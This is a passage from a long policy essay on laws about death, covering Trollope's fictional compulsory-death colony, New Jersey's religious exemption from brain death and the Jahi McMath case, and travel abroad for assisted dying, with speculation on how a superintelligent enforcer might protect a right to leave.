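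A poorer man would have needed money to live on as well as a free passage, or escaping the college would have left him destitute. Neverbend planned to confiscate everything a runaway owned. He also saw that once one or two rich men had escaped, it would be almost impossible to enforce the law against people who couldn't afford to leave.

### If everyone has somewhere safe to go

A single superintelligence, unlike a gunboat, could stay permanently and offer everyone a home, an income and medical care in another community. It would then have much less reason to abolish the law, which would become "die or leave", as it would under Brian Barry's rule on expulsion. Neverbend notices that this would give him part of what he wants, because the colony would at least be rid of the old men if they all ran off to Sydney.

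Leaving would still be a great loss for Crasweller. He turned a wilderness into his farm, Little Christchurch, and he wants to keep living there, near Eva. But an old promise can reasonably count for more when only a home is at stake, not a life. Someone who voted for the law, or who moved to the island as an adult knowing about it, has little cause for complaint if the colony later asks them to go. If that proves to be a mistake, the colony can compensate them or let them back in. The enforcer could therefore hold people to an earlier agreement to leave, but never to one to die.

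If no other community will admit people of sixty-seven, or if someone is too frail to travel, the enforcer has to protect them where they are. Tallowax could then stay at home without needing his carving knife. The colony could keep its college and ceremonies for volunteers, but it would lose the power to compel anyone, which is the part of the law that Britain was right to stop.

### Islanders born after the vote

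Jack is twenty-one, and both he and Eva were born after the vote. The colony tattoos each baby's date of birth on its back, but Trollope never shows anyone asking newcomers, or young people when they come of age, whether they accept the law. The population has grown from a few hundred to 250,000, so most islanders must have arrived or been born there since the founding.

Jack's staying on the island doesn't show that he consents to the law, though Neverbend might say it does. The island is Jack's home, and his own death under the law is forty-six years away, so he has no reason to leave yet. He tells his father that he never cared whether the old men were deposited, and that he took Crasweller's side because of Eva and because he hated her previous suitor. Formally asking people at twenty-one whether they accept the law would at least make them think about it, but a yes at that age could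 not bind them to die, any more than Crasweller's yes at about forty bound him.

People like Jack and Eva also have a stronger claim than the founders to remain on the island past sixty-seven, since they never agreed to leave. The original law let settlers over fifty-five live out their lives in the colony, without honours or access to the college gardens. The colony could offer the same terms to everyone born there. It would then have to accept having some old people, as its founders were prepared to do.

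Neverbend draws the opposite conclusion. On the voyage he decides that the law should have begun with people not yet born, and he wants to train them from infancy to look forward to the date. He expects the fear to fade once nobody can remember a neighbour who lived longer. Eva half agrees, saying that she might not mind so much if fathers had died this way for five hundred years. They may be right about how people would feel, but the plan would apply the law only to people who had no vote on it, and would shape their wishes before they could judge it. Nozick's ban on designed wants was meant to prevent much the same thing. If someone raised this way told an official at sixty-seven that they were willing to die, the official would have less reason to believe them than the lieutenant had to believe Crasweller.

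## Two legal definitions of death: New Jersey's religious exemption and Jahi McMath

Neverbend's law applied to every islander, whatever they thought about dying, but New Jersey's rule on death depends on the patient's religious beliefs. If two patients have the same brain injury, a doctor there may have to declare one dead and keep treating the other as alive.

### How brain death became legal death

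Doctors once treated a person as dead when the heart and breathing had stopped for good. Mechanical ventilators complicated this because they can keep oxygen reaching the heart of a patient whose brain no longer works at all. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes how a Harvard Medical School committee published a definition of irreversible coma in 1968, and how the American states then passed differing statutes.

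The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, tried to end the confusion in 1980 with the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, a person is dead after either the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or the irreversible end of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The second condition is *brain death*. A large majority of states adopted the act with little or no change, according to *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023).

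New Jersey did not adopt the uniform act. *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* (Son and Setta, 2018) reports that Governor Thomas Kean vetoed it because it made no allowance for religious objectors. Most forms of Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Judaism and many varieties of Buddhism reject brain death. A state bioethics commission then argued that the definition of death should be rooted in science but is still a choice society makes, influenced partly by religion. The commission proposed a religious exemption, which became law in 1991.

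The *New Jersey Declaration of Death Act* normally lets doctors declare death by either test. But a doctor may not use neurological criteria if they have "reason to believe" that doing so "would violate the personal religious beliefs of the individual". The doctor must then wait until the patient's heart and breathing have irreversibly stopped.

The exemption depends on the patient's religious belief, but it applies only inside New Jersey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that two New Jersey families went to court after doctors in Philadelphia found their sons brain-dead. Pennsylvania has no such exemption, so the boys lost the protection of their home state's law when they went to hospital there. The Act doesn't require patients to live in New Jersey, so a family from elsewhere can gain the same protection by moving a patient to the state.

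### From Oakland to New Jersey

Jahi McMath was thirteen when surgeons at Children's Hospital Oakland, in California, operated on her throat on 9 December 2013 to treat sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing. She woke up and asked for a popsicle, but then she bled heavily and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but her brain had gone without enough oxygen. Two of the hospital's doctors concluded that she was brain-dead, and her California death certificate is dated 12 December.

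Her mother, Latasha Winkfield, went to court to keep her on the ventilator. The family's lawyers, Dolan and Kirby, recount the hearings in their *Petition for Writ of Mandate/Prohibition or Other Appropriate Relief* (2013). California requires an independent second doctor to confirm brain death, and Judge Evelio Grillo ruled that the hospital's doctors did not meet this requirement because both were on its medical staff. Five doctors from another institution declined to examine her. The two sides then agreed on Paul Fisher, the chief of child neurology at Stanford, who also found her brain-dead. On 24 December Grillo accepted this as clear and convincing evidence. "I wish I could fix it," he told the family, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge rules over life support* (2013). He left the ventilator on until 30 December so that they could appeal.

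The family argued that California's definition of death violated Jahi's freedom of religion and her right to privacy. They relied on an earlier case in which a court let a conservator stop treatment for a man in a vegetative state. They reasoned that if a guardian can refuse treatment for a patient who can't speak, a guardian can also insist on it. But that man was legally alive, whereas Grillo had ruled that Jahi was dead, and a dead person has no treatment to accept or refuse. The family therefore had to establish that she was alive before her right to choose treatment could help her, and they wanted her religion to decide that question.

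The ruling also made it harder to take her anywhere else. Her mother wanted surgeons to fit a breathing tube and a feeding tube for the journey. Children's Hospital Oakland (2013) replied that surgery on the body of a deceased person was not appropriate medical practice. The two sides agreed that she could leave without the operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Jahi McMath moved from hospital; destination undisclosed* (2014) reported that on 5 January 2014 the hospital released her to the coroner, who released her to her mother.

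In the same way, a community could cancel someone's right to leave by defining her as dead, because nobody recognises such a right in a dead body. An enforcer that protected the right would have to let a patient leave even after her community had declared her dead, if she had asked for this beforehand or someone entitled to speak for her asked now.

A hospital in New Jersey fitted Jahi McMath's breathing and feeding tubes. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) describes her as "statutorily resurrected", and for the next four and a half years doctors treated her as a living patient in a coma. She spent most of that time on a ventilator in an apartment. She died on 22 June 2018. Her mother told the Los Angeles Times (2018) that the causes were excessive bleeding and liver failure after an operation for an intestinal problem. The law professor Thaddeus Pope has collected both of her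 death certificates in *Jahi McMath*.

The date of death also affected how much money the family could claim. TheBlaze (2017) reports that California capped damages for the wrongful death of a child at $250,000 but did not cap damages for an injury, since an injured child may need care for decades. In 2017 a California judge left open the possibility that McMath was alive, and a jury trial was due to begin in February 2019. After her death the malpractice suit was dismissed, as was a federal suit against the state, so no jury decided whether she had been alive in New Jersey.

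### The dispute over her condition

The neurologist Alan Shewmon examined McMath in December 2014. She did not respond, had no brainstem reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe during about twenty seconds off the ventilator. Yet Shewmon (2018), in *Truly Reconciling the Case of Jahi McMath*, argues that the original diagnosis was wrong. A scan nine months after the injury showed that much of her brain's structure had survived, which he thinks would have been impossible if its blood supply had ever stopped completely. She had also started puberty and menstruated three times. He suggests that blood flow to her brain had been too weak to detect or to let the brain function, but strong enough to keep many of its cells alive.

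Shewmon also believes McMath was sometimes conscious. Her mother said she responded to people about three times a week, for around half an hour. Shewmon analysed 48 of the family's videos, which contained 189 commands to move part of her body, and left out the quick jerks that the spinal cord can produce by itself. She moved more often during periods when she was being given commands than at other times. The body part her family had named also moved sooner, and was more often the next to move, than chance would predict.

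Lewis (2018) called for reputable examiners to repeat the formal evaluation in *Reconciling the Case of Jahi McMath*. Zisfein argues in *A Few Words on the Saga of Jahi McMath* that the original diagnosis met published standards and that no later neurological examination showed evidence of life. Shewmon replied that a single examination could easily miss brief periods of awareness, and that specialists would have to watch McMath in shifts for up to a week, which nobody did before she died.

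The videos are far from a controlled test, since the family decided when to film and what to submit. Shewmon answers that the family would have had to make and discard hundreds or even thousands of videos to get these results by chance. McMath's puberty is stronger evidence that part of her brain was working, but it does not show that she was conscious. Bernat reports that up to half of patients who pass the standard tests for brain death still have some hormone function in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. This supports Shewmon's broader complaint that the tests don't establish that *all* the brain's functions have ended, as the law requires.

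According to *When does life end?*, Jahi McMath's is the one contested case of consciousness returning after a diagnosis of brain death. But hospitals nearly always withdraw support soon after the diagnosis, so a patient who might have improved would die before anybody noticed. Any evidence that McMath improved exists only because New Jersey had a different rule. This is a reason for an enforcer to let communities set different rules, because if they all stopped treatment at the same point, it would be very hard to learn whether that point was too early.

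### Evidence of belief

The Act protects the patient's beliefs, but Jahi was thirteen and could not speak, so her mother chose which rule applied. The family objected on Christian grounds, but most forms of Christianity accept brain death, according to Son and Setta, so a doctor who knew only the family's religion would probably have misjudged their view. Jahi may well have shared her mother's faith, but few children of that age have considered whether someone whose brain has stopped working is still alive. Parents who refuse treatment for a child claim a similar authority, usually with the opposite result.

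For a patient of any age, the doctor can rely on medical records, a relative, or anyone else who knows the patient's religious beliefs. The Act requires no signed form or proof of religious membership, and "reason to believe" is a low standard. In New Jersey, one credible report is probably enough to keep a ventilator on, whereas Missouri demanded clear and convincing evidence before letting Nancy Cruzan's parents stop her feeding. Both standards err on the side of keeping the patient on life support.

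When New Jersey revised its medical rules in 2007, a member of the public asked what responsibility doctors have to find out what a patient believes. The state medical board answered in the New Jersey Register's *Declarations of Death Upon the Basis of Neurological Criteria* (2007) that it was confident doctors would learn of any objection from the family or the records. It declined to discuss which religions reject brain death, which keeps officials out of theology. But an unconscious patient with no visitors and no record of her beliefs falls under the ordinary rule, whatever she believed.

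Son and Setta interviewed nineteen chaplains and heads of ethics committees at New Jersey hospitals. Four did not know the exemption existed. Five of the eighteen who completed the interview reported a total of about 30 to 36 exemptions at their hospitals over five years, and none knew of a refusal. Three of the five said the patients were Orthodox Jews, and one gave a non-religious reason, which the Act doesn't cover. Hospitals kept no official count, so the true number is probably higher.

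The Act has no procedure for relatives who disagree. A man's sister might tell the doctor that he believed a person whose heart is beating is alive, while his wife insists that he gave up this belief years ago. The doctor has to decide only whether there is still reason to believe that he would object, not which of them is right. On that reading, the sister will usually win if her account is credible.

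But keeping him legally alive does not settle how long treatment should last. His wife could still argue that he would have refused the ventilator, just as Cruzan's parents argued that she would have refused the feeding tube. McMath's mother, who had fought for years to keep her daughter alive, eventually decided against further surgery.

### Who pays

Before New Jersey passed the Act, the court in *Cavagnaro v. Hanover Insurance Co.* ruled that supporting a brain-dead patient's body in hospital for possible organ donation was not medical treatment, so insurance did not cover it and the family had to pay. The Act therefore forbids insurers and public programmes from denying coverage "solely because of that individual's personal religious beliefs" about brain death. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for McMath's care, according to Knowt's *Aviv.What Does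 It Mean to Die.2018*, a set of notes on a New Yorker article.

Without this clause, only rich families could use the exemption for long. So far it has probably cost the public fairly little, because few families use it and most of these patients' hearts soon stop. Son and Setta cite a 1998 review by Shewmon that found 175 cases in which a body survived for at least a week after brain death, but only four in which it survived for more than a year. Better machines could lengthen survival and raise the cost. If an enforcer could keep any heart beating for centuries, somebody would have to decide how much of the common wealth each such patient could use.

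### Other compromises

New York requires hospitals to make "reasonable accommodations" for people with religious or moral objections to brain death. This rule covers more kinds of objection than New Jersey's exemption but gives families much less. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* says that in New York and California the family gets a reasonable period, but the patient is still legally dead. In Nevada, hospitals have to withdraw support within 24 hours of declaring brain death, and the family may have to pay for any support given.

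A few extra days help relatives who need to gather or to accept what has happened, but not someone who believes that switching off the ventilator kills the patient, because the hospital will still switch it off.

In New Jersey a believer has to object to brain death, or have somebody object on their behalf, whereas in Japan brain death does not count as death unless a transplant is planned. Kato (2013) writes in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* that Japan's 1997 transplant law let doctors determine brain death only when they were going to take the patient's organs. Parliament revised the law in 2009, but death by heart and lung criteria remained the default.

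*Informed consent for the diagnosis of brain death* proposes asking the family's permission before doctors begin the tests. The same definition of death would apply to everyone, and a family could decline for any reason, including fear that the tests might harm the patient. This treats religious and non-religious objectors equally, but it gives the decision to relatives, who may not share the patient's views.

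### One definition or a conscience exemption?

Supporters of a single definition worry that exemptions will make other families doubt brain death. Some might then refuse to let a hospital disconnect a ventilator or to donate organs, and others might find it harder to grieve. Keeping a brain-dead patient on a ventilator can also take resources from other patients. In 2008 the parents of Motl Brody, a twelve-year-old Orthodox Jewish boy in Washington, went to court to keep him on a ventilator, and the hospital argued that it needed the resources for living children. His heart stopped before the court ruled.

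These are serious concerns, but there is little evidence that they have come true in New Jersey. Son and Setta found few exemptions, although they did not study donation rates, costs or how long the patients survived. People also object under a uniform rule. The Cleveland Clinic, in a state with no exemption, received thirteen requests between 2005 and 2013 to continue support for brain-dead patients.

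The American Academy of Neurology holds that brain death is death and that doctors have no ethical duty to treat a dead person. According to *Death pluralism*, the academy accepts that hospitals may sometimes have to accommodate sincere objections, but only for practical reasons such as avoiding lawsuits. If the academy is right, the exemption makes the law classify some dead people as alive, because religious belief doesn't affect whether someone is dead.

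New Jersey's commission would reply that medicine can establish that a brain has stopped working, but not whether a person is dead when a machine keeps the rest of the body going. A believer and a neurologist may agree on every test result and still disagree about that. This is a good answer as long as the patient's brain really has stopped, but somebody who claimed that a conscious patient was dead would be wrong about the facts. An enforcer could let people choose between definitions of death in borderline cases without letting a community define its living members as dead at seventy.

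The best argument for an exemption is the harm believers can suffer without one. Cho Fook Cheng was an elderly Taiwanese Buddhist whose doctors in Boston found him brain-dead after a heart attack. His family believed that removing the ventilator would harm him in all his future lives. They eventually agreed to stop the medicine that kept his heart beating, but were deeply distressed by what they saw as a dishonourable death. Allowing him more time on the ventilator would have used hospital resources, but it would not have forced anyone else to accept his view of death.

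The lawyer Robert Olick, whose ideas shaped the New Jersey law, argued that the need for uniformity should yield to the religious beliefs of a distinct minority. He later asked whether the objection has to be religious. It is hard to see why it should, since an atheist who rejects brain death after careful thought has as much at stake as a believer. One of Son and Setta's hospitals had apparently already accepted a non-religious reason.

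### The failed revision of the uniform act

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission began to consider revising its 1980 act, partly because the standard tests do not show that every brain function has ended. Its committees generally favoured changing the law to fit medical practice instead of making the tests stricter. They also considered letting families who reject brain death forbid doctors to declare it, which could have extended something like New Jersey's exemption to other states.

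One proposal would have replaced the whole-brain standard with criteria including permanent coma and loss of brainstem reflexes. Catholic bishops objected that this would let doctors declare patients dead while part of the brain still worked, Angelus News reported as the commission met in July 2023. The committee's leaders later told participants that they had "decided to pause" the work and would schedule no more drafting meetings, according to Heartland Daily News.

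*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on an article from late 2025, treats the attempt as a failure. It says the original act relied on a belief that the body dies quickly once the brain stops coordinating it. The commissioners learned that a body can survive for years afterward, and could not agree on what this implied. The 1980 wording was therefore still unrevised at the start of 2026, and New Jersey still had its exemption.

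The revision also raised the question of whether death requires an *irreversible* loss of function or only a *permanent* one, which would matter greatly under a superintelligence. Bernat calls a loss irreversible if nobody can restore the function with available technology, and permanent if it will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse it. Today the two usually coincide. If a superintelligence could restart almost any heart or repair almost any brain, hardly anyone would meet the irreversible standard, and a person would meet the permanent standard only once someone had decided not to try. The parents in the imagined family, who refuse life extension, would need to be the ones who make that decision.

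### What an enforcer would have to register

An enforcer could keep a register of each person's chosen rule, so that nobody had to guess the beliefs of a patient who couldn't communicate. People shouldn't have to give reasons for their choices, but each entry should describe the treatment they want and not just name a religion. McMath's doctors would have learned very little from the name of a religion. The entry should state whether the person counts as dead when the brain has stopped but the heart has not, how long machines should run, and whether anyone may try to restore lost functions. It should also name someone to speak for the person if something happens that the entry doesn't cover.

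People should be able to change their entries privately, at any time while they understand the choice. If the son's neighbours could read the register, he might keep an entry he no longer believed in to hide that he had rejected their view of death. A change that asks for more treatment should take effect at once, since the person can withdraw it later. One that asks for less could take effect after a month. Someone who is already dying and clearly refuses treatment should not have to wait, because the delay would take away the choice. Once a person can no longer decide, relatives could present evidence that the entry was forced or out of date, but they should not be able to replace it with their own wishes.

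The enforcer would also need to check old entries. A woman who chose the brain test at thirty, when brain damage was incurable, might choose differently at ninety if doctors could repair it. The enforcer should tell her about the new treatment and ask again. If she is already unconscious, it should treat her old answer as evidence of what she wanted, but not as a refusal of a treatment she had never heard of.

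Many people would never make an entry, just as few people write living wills, so the default would matter. If the default were permanent support, anyone who had not filled in a form would never be allowed to die. Immediate withdrawal would leave no time to find a relative or discover a mistake. A better default would continue support for perhaps a month, then apply the brain test unless someone had produced credible evidence that the patient would object or a treatment offered a real chance of recovery.

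For a child, parents could ask for more time than the default but not for less. A mother like McMath's could keep her daughter on a ventilator without moving her across the country, at least until she reached the limit on common resources. Once the daughter in the imagined family was old enough to understand the question, the enforcer would ask her privately, and her answer would replace her parents'.

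## Travelling to another jurisdiction for an assisted death

New Jersey let Jahi McMath's mother bring her from California and use the state's exemption from its brain-death rules, but it allows assisted dying only for residents. Judith Govatos, who had advanced lymphoma, wanted the option of a New Jersey doctor's help to die but was ineligible because she lived in neighbouring Delaware. She died in November 2025, while her lawsuit against the residency rule was still before the courts.

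Assisted dying laws are the closest current parallel to neighbouring communities with opposite rules on death. Whether a person can use another place's law depends on whether that place admits them, how their own government treats anyone who helps them, and what the journey costs.

### Who may come in

Switzerland allows foreigners to travel there for an assisted death, though its legislators may not have intended this. Since 1942, Swiss law has made it a crime to help someone die only if the helper has selfish motives. According to *Assisted dying from an international perspective and the debate in Germany*, the lawmakers were thinking of help from individuals, not organisations. *Assisted dying*, an English physician's account, describes how two groups called EXIT began using this wording in 1982 to help Swiss residents. Dignitas later did the same for people from abroad.

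Oregon's assisted dying law, in force since 1997, originally covered only residents. A doctor sued, and in March 2022 the state agreed to stop enforcing the residency requirement (Pascone, 2023, *HB 2279 Staff Measure Summary*). The legislature repealed the requirement in 2023. In Vermont, Lynda Bluestein of Connecticut sued and won an exemption for herself in a March 2023 settlement. Maine Public's *Vermont becomes first state to waive residency requirement* (2023) reports that the governor signed a bill in May that removed the residency requirement for everyone else.

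New Jersey defended its residency requirement in court, and a federal appeals court upheld it on 5 December 2025. Judge Stephanos Bibas's opinion, *Bryman v. Murphy* (Bibas, 2025), gives three reasons for limiting the practice to residents. New Jersey can protect its doctors from its own courts but not from those of Pennsylvania, where helping someone die is a crime. The limit also avoids friction with states that forbid the practice. Finally, New Jersey bans insurance policies and other contracts that press patients to go through with a request, but it can't regulate contracts made under another state's law. Compassion & Choices' *Bryman v. Murphy*, a case history by the group that brought the suit, lists no further appeal.

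None of these reasons suggests that Govatos herself was under pressure. New Jersey might also have protected its doctors by requiring visitors to stay in the state until they died. The court answered that the state didn't have to choose the narrowest possible rule.

The ruling also left Govatos free to meet the residency requirement by moving to New Jersey. American citizens have a right to move to another state and be treated like anyone else there, and she could have proved her residency with a driving licence or a tax return. For a woman with months to live, moving would have meant spending some of that time setting up a new home.

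The Isle of Man, a self-governing island between Britain and Ireland, has an assisted dying law that received royal assent in October 2026 but will not take effect before April 2028. Christian Today's *Isle of Man assisted suicide bill receives Royal Assent* reports that a patient must have less than a year to live and have lived on the island for at least five years. Someone who moves there after such a diagnosis will almost certainly die before qualifying.

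### What happens to people who help

Suicide is not a crime in England and Wales, so a person who travels abroad for an assisted death breaks no law. In November 2020, when new pandemic restrictions covered travel abroad, the health secretary told Parliament that making this journey was a reasonable excuse to leave home.

A relative who helps, however, can be prosecuted under the Suicide Act 1961. Encouraging or assisting a suicide carries up to 14 years in prison, although the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any charge. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would be prosecuted if he took her to Switzerland. The director would not say which factors would count. If the risk was high, she would have to travel while she could still manage without her husband, and so die sooner.

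She won in *Regina (Purdy) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2009), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and lets a state interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". The judges held that the law on helpers did not meet this condition unless the director published a policy for this offence. They did not legalise assistance or promise that her husband would go unpunished. But people who need help to travel can hardly use a right to leave if they can't find out what will happen to those who help them.

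The resulting policy is the Crown Prosecution Service's *Suicide* (2010), updated in 2014. Prosecutors first ask whether there is enough evidence, then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Peped's *Extract 2* reproduces some of the factors that count against prosecution: the helper acted wholly out of compassion, gave only minor help, tried to talk the person out of it, or reported the death and cooperated with the police.

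Few helpers are prosecuted. The CPS's *Latest Assisted Suicide Figures* (2026) records that police referred 209 cases to prosecutors between April 2009 and March 2026. Prosecutors dropped 131 and the police withdrew 42. The Attorney General told Parliament that the Director of Public Prosecutions had consented to prosecution in only six of the 199 cases up to March 2025 (Hermer, 2025, *Suicide*). Five of those prosecutions succeeded. These figures cover all suspected assistance, including help given at home.

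For most families who help a relative travel abroad for an assisted death, the main penalty is the investigation itself. *Assisted Dying/Assisted Suicide* (2024), a report by the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee, quotes a witness who went to Dignitas with a sister and their dying mother. The police questioned the witness under caution for two hours and examined their bank account. Two years passed before prosecutors dropped the case, and the legal fees came to thousands of pounds. The report also quotes Lord Falconer, who has tried several times to change the law. He complained that the state lets people go to Switzerland and lets others help them, then investigates their loved ones.

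A helper can also lose an inheritance. Prosecutors did not charge a man named Morris who helped his wife travel to Switzerland, but the High Court ruled in 2024 that his help triggered the forfeiture rule, which stops people from profiting from a death they unlawfully assisted. Pollard and Allum (2026), in *Terminally Ill Adults (End Of Life) Bill Rejected*, explain that he inherited only because the court granted him relief from the rule.

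Doctors are cautious too. Dignitas wants a medical report no more than three or four months old, but the British Medical Association advises doctors not to write one for this purpose. The regulator accepts that doctors may hand over existing records if the patient formally requests them. One witness told the committee that hospice staff had privately expressed support but could not officially discuss the plan with the patient. The law therefore discourages conversations with the professionals best placed to notice that a patient is depressed or that a relative is pressuring her.

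### What the journey costs

The British government doesn't count the people who travel. The campaign group My Death, My Decision cites figures from the Swiss organisation Dignitas showing that 43 people from Great Britain died at Dignitas in 2025, up from 37 in 2024. That brought the total since 1998 to 651, which LBC puts at almost 16 per cent of all deaths at Dignitas. Others go elsewhere in Switzerland. Life Circle, a smaller group, said it had helped 11 UK citizens to die in 2019.

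Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for a change in the law, calculated in 2017 that the whole process cost between £6,500 and more than £15,000. Its later *Time for Choice* gives an average of £15,000. A Dignitas representative told the committee that the organisation reduces its fees for people who can't afford them, and waives them if necessary, but families still have to pay for the journey.

Travelling for an assisted death also takes time, and the patient has to be well enough to make the journey. Someone with a disease such as motor neurone disease may lose the ability to travel well before she wants to die. A witness told the committee that their mother, who died sooner than she would otherwise have chosen, took the first appointment she could get because in another three months she might have been unable to move.

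Many people also reported in written submissions that patients travel for an assisted death earlier than they otherwise would. Most of this evidence comes from relatives and from people who want to change the law, and it doesn't establish how many patients go early or how many months they lose. It is still credible, because anyone with a worsening illness who has to cross a border has a reason to go before they become too ill to travel. A ban meant to protect life can therefore lead some patients to die sooner than they would have without it.

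People who can get an assisted death close to home don't have to die early while they are still fit to travel. Dignitas had 2,385 members in the UK at the end of 2025, more than fifty for every Briton who died there that year. Most of these members are presumably keeping the option in reserve. They can wait only while they are fit to fly, whereas a patient in Oregon can wait until almost the end of her life and may never want an assisted death.

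Some of the burden falls on the family. For *Views, Attitudes and Challenges When Supporting a Family Member* (2024), the nursing researcher Daniel Sperling interviewed ten Israelis who had supported someone through a journey to Switzerland. Israel prohibits assisted dying, and some of them feared arrest. One woman took her father while her mother and sister stayed behind, and she could hear them crying as the door closed. Her mother later sold her house to repay the loan for the trip. When the daughter told an ultra-Orthodox colleague about the plan, he called her a killer. Another participant asked the Swiss authorities to avoid the word "suicide" on the death certificate, fearing that the cemetery would refuse an ordinary burial.

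Several people Sperling interviewed valued having a set date for the death, because it let them say goodbye properly and ask questions they would never otherwise have asked. He found his participants mainly through press coverage, so the interviews probably leave out families who kept the journey secret and relatives who refused any involvement in the journey.

### Does an open border defeat a ban?

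A community that forbids assisted dying may want to protect members who would ask for it during a bad month, or because a relative wanted them to die. If a neighbouring community admits them, the ban does little more than delay them, as in Scott Alexander's Archipelago, and only the neighbouring community's safeguards protect them.

So far, few people from outside Oregon have used its assisted dying law since the state dropped its residency requirement, although critics expected "death tourism". The Lund Report's *Oregon Death With Dignity prescriptions grew last year as reported deaths declined* (2025) found that slightly fewer outsiders used the law in 2024 than in 2023. In 2025, 37 people who received a prescription under the law lived outside Oregon, about 6 per cent of the total, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025*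 (2026).

British figures suggest that a ban has a large effect even when people may leave. Oregon has a little over four million inhabitants and recorded 400 deaths under its law in 2025. Great Britain has about sixteen times as many people, and 43 of them died at Dignitas. Per head, that is less than a hundredth of Oregon's rate. Counting deaths at the other Swiss organisations would raise the British rate, but it would still be lower than Oregon's.

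Supporters of the ban could take this as proof that it protects people, and some of those who stayed at home may well have been depressed or under pressure and later glad they had not gone. But the ban deters people mostly through expense, paperwork and fear of the police, which are poor tests of whether a wish is genuine. A poor woman who lives alone and has wanted an assisted death for two years may be unable to afford the plane ticket that greedy heirs could buy for a relative they are pressuring.

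Closing the border would stop the heirs, but it would also trap her. A residency requirement did this to Govatos and to Andrea Sealy, a Pennsylvanian with breast cancer who joined the same lawsuit and also died before it ended. If every place that permitted assisted dying required residency, only people healthy enough to move house could use the right to leave.

A better arrangement would keep the home community's safeguards in force when a patient travels for an assisted death. A community that forbids assisted dying could require, for example, a thirty-day wait and a conversation with a doctor it chooses, and the place that admits her would have to respect both. The home community could delay her assisted death but not block it, and the wait would be shorter for someone with only weeks to live.

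### The British bills and the fear of pressure

Britain could end most of these journeys by changing its law, but its legislators declined to do so twice in 2026. On 17 March, the Scottish Parliament voted 69 to 57 against a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults (Associated Press, *Scottish lawmakers reject bill to let terminally ill people end their lives*, 2026).

The bill for England and Wales came closer to becoming law. The House of Commons passed it by 23 votes in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the unelected House of Lords, where members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Lauren Edwards brought back an almost identical bill, which the Commons rejected by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). More than 50 Labour MPs and peers have since asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to make time for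 another vote. His office replied that any change was a matter for Parliament (Mansfield, *Welsh Labour MPs back fresh push for assisted dying law*). In early December 2026, assisted dying was still unlawful in England, Wales and Scotland.

Under the English bill, many patients with a slow disease like Debbie Purdy's would still have had to go abroad, because it covered only people with less than six months to live. It also required patients to live in England or Wales, so people living elsewhere could not have travelled there for an assisted death.

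Opponents of both bills mainly feared that ill, elderly or disabled people would ask to die because they felt like a burden. Pam Duncan-Glancy, a member of the Scottish Parliament, said that "disabled people don't have real choices in life". The Paralympian Baroness Tanni Grey-Thompson argued that nobody chooses freely if an assisted death is available and the care they need to live is not. The Irish Times' *Scottish parliament votes against legalising assisted dying after emotional debate* (2026) reported one campaign group's claim that a quarter of the people in Scotland who would benefit from palliative care were not receiving it. The group also worried that abusive partners might influence a victim's request to die.

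The usual safeguards address some of this. In New Jersey a patient must ask twice aloud and once in writing, and the doctor must confirm that she is mentally competent and acting voluntarily. The English bill required two doctors to agree on the diagnosis and prognosis. It also required an independent check for coercion and approval by a panel of experts. Both schemes exclude children, although a few countries let some minors ask. Both also have a great advantage over the prosecution policy, because somebody examines the request while the patient is alive.

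Oregon has the longest record among the American states. In 2025, 92 per cent of the patients who died under its law were in hospice care, half had a university degree, and all those whose insurance status was known had health insurance. Their most common concerns were losing autonomy and being less able to do what made life enjoyable, each at 89 per cent. This is good evidence against the fear that the people who die under the law are mainly poor and can't get care. It is much weaker evidence about pressure from families, because pressure that a patient hides from her doctor won't appear in the figures.

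Evidence on care in general is also fairly reassuring. The House of Commons committee found no sign that palliative care had got worse in places that introduced assisted dying, which Humanists UK's *Assisted dying* (2024) quotes with approval. That doesn't answer Grey-Thompson, since care can be inadequate without getting worse.

Relying on a prognosis is a weakness because doctors can misjudge how long a patient has left. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and MP, told the Commons that when he has to judge whether someone has six months left, "I am as often wrong as I am right". In Oregon, 24 of the 400 patients who died in 2025 had lived more than six months after receiving their prescription. The number of mistaken forecasts is probably higher, because nobody can know how long the others would have lived.

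### Which costs a superintelligence could remove

A superintelligent enforcer could remove most of the practical burdens. Even if a patient could no longer sit up, it could take her to another community free of charge, with a nurse beside her. She would then not have to die in March for fear of being unable to travel in June. It could also forecast far more accurately how long she had left.

The court's three reasons for New Jersey's rule would also be much weaker, because they all arise from the limit of each state's power at its border. An enforcer could forbid Pennsylvania to prosecute a New Jersey doctor, keep the peace if Pennsylvania objected, and cancel a contract that pressured a patient to die, no matter where it was signed.

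It should protect relatives in the same way, but not unconditionally, since some of them will be pressuring the patient. A helper could tell the enforcer about the journey before it began. Someone independent would then see the patient alone, and if she clearly wanted to go, the helper would be safe from prosecution and could inherit as usual. Families like Morris's would know before they left whether the helper was protected, and a mother who was being bullied into going could say so in time to be saved.

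The Oregon and New Jersey laws and both failed bills cover only people expected to die within six months. If the enforcer could cure nearly every illness, hardly anyone would qualify except by refusing the cure. A community that wanted to let its members die on request would need a different test, such as how long the person had wanted to die.

Pressure would be harder to remove. The enforcer could pay for care, so that no daughter had to give up her job to nurse her mother. It could detect threats if people were willing to be watched that closely. But a woman may feel like a burden even if no one has threatened her or complained. One of Sperling's interviewees recalled his mother saying she would not become one of those widows who decline and live with their children. Even an observer who knew everything about her might be unsure whether she said this out of pride, love or fear.

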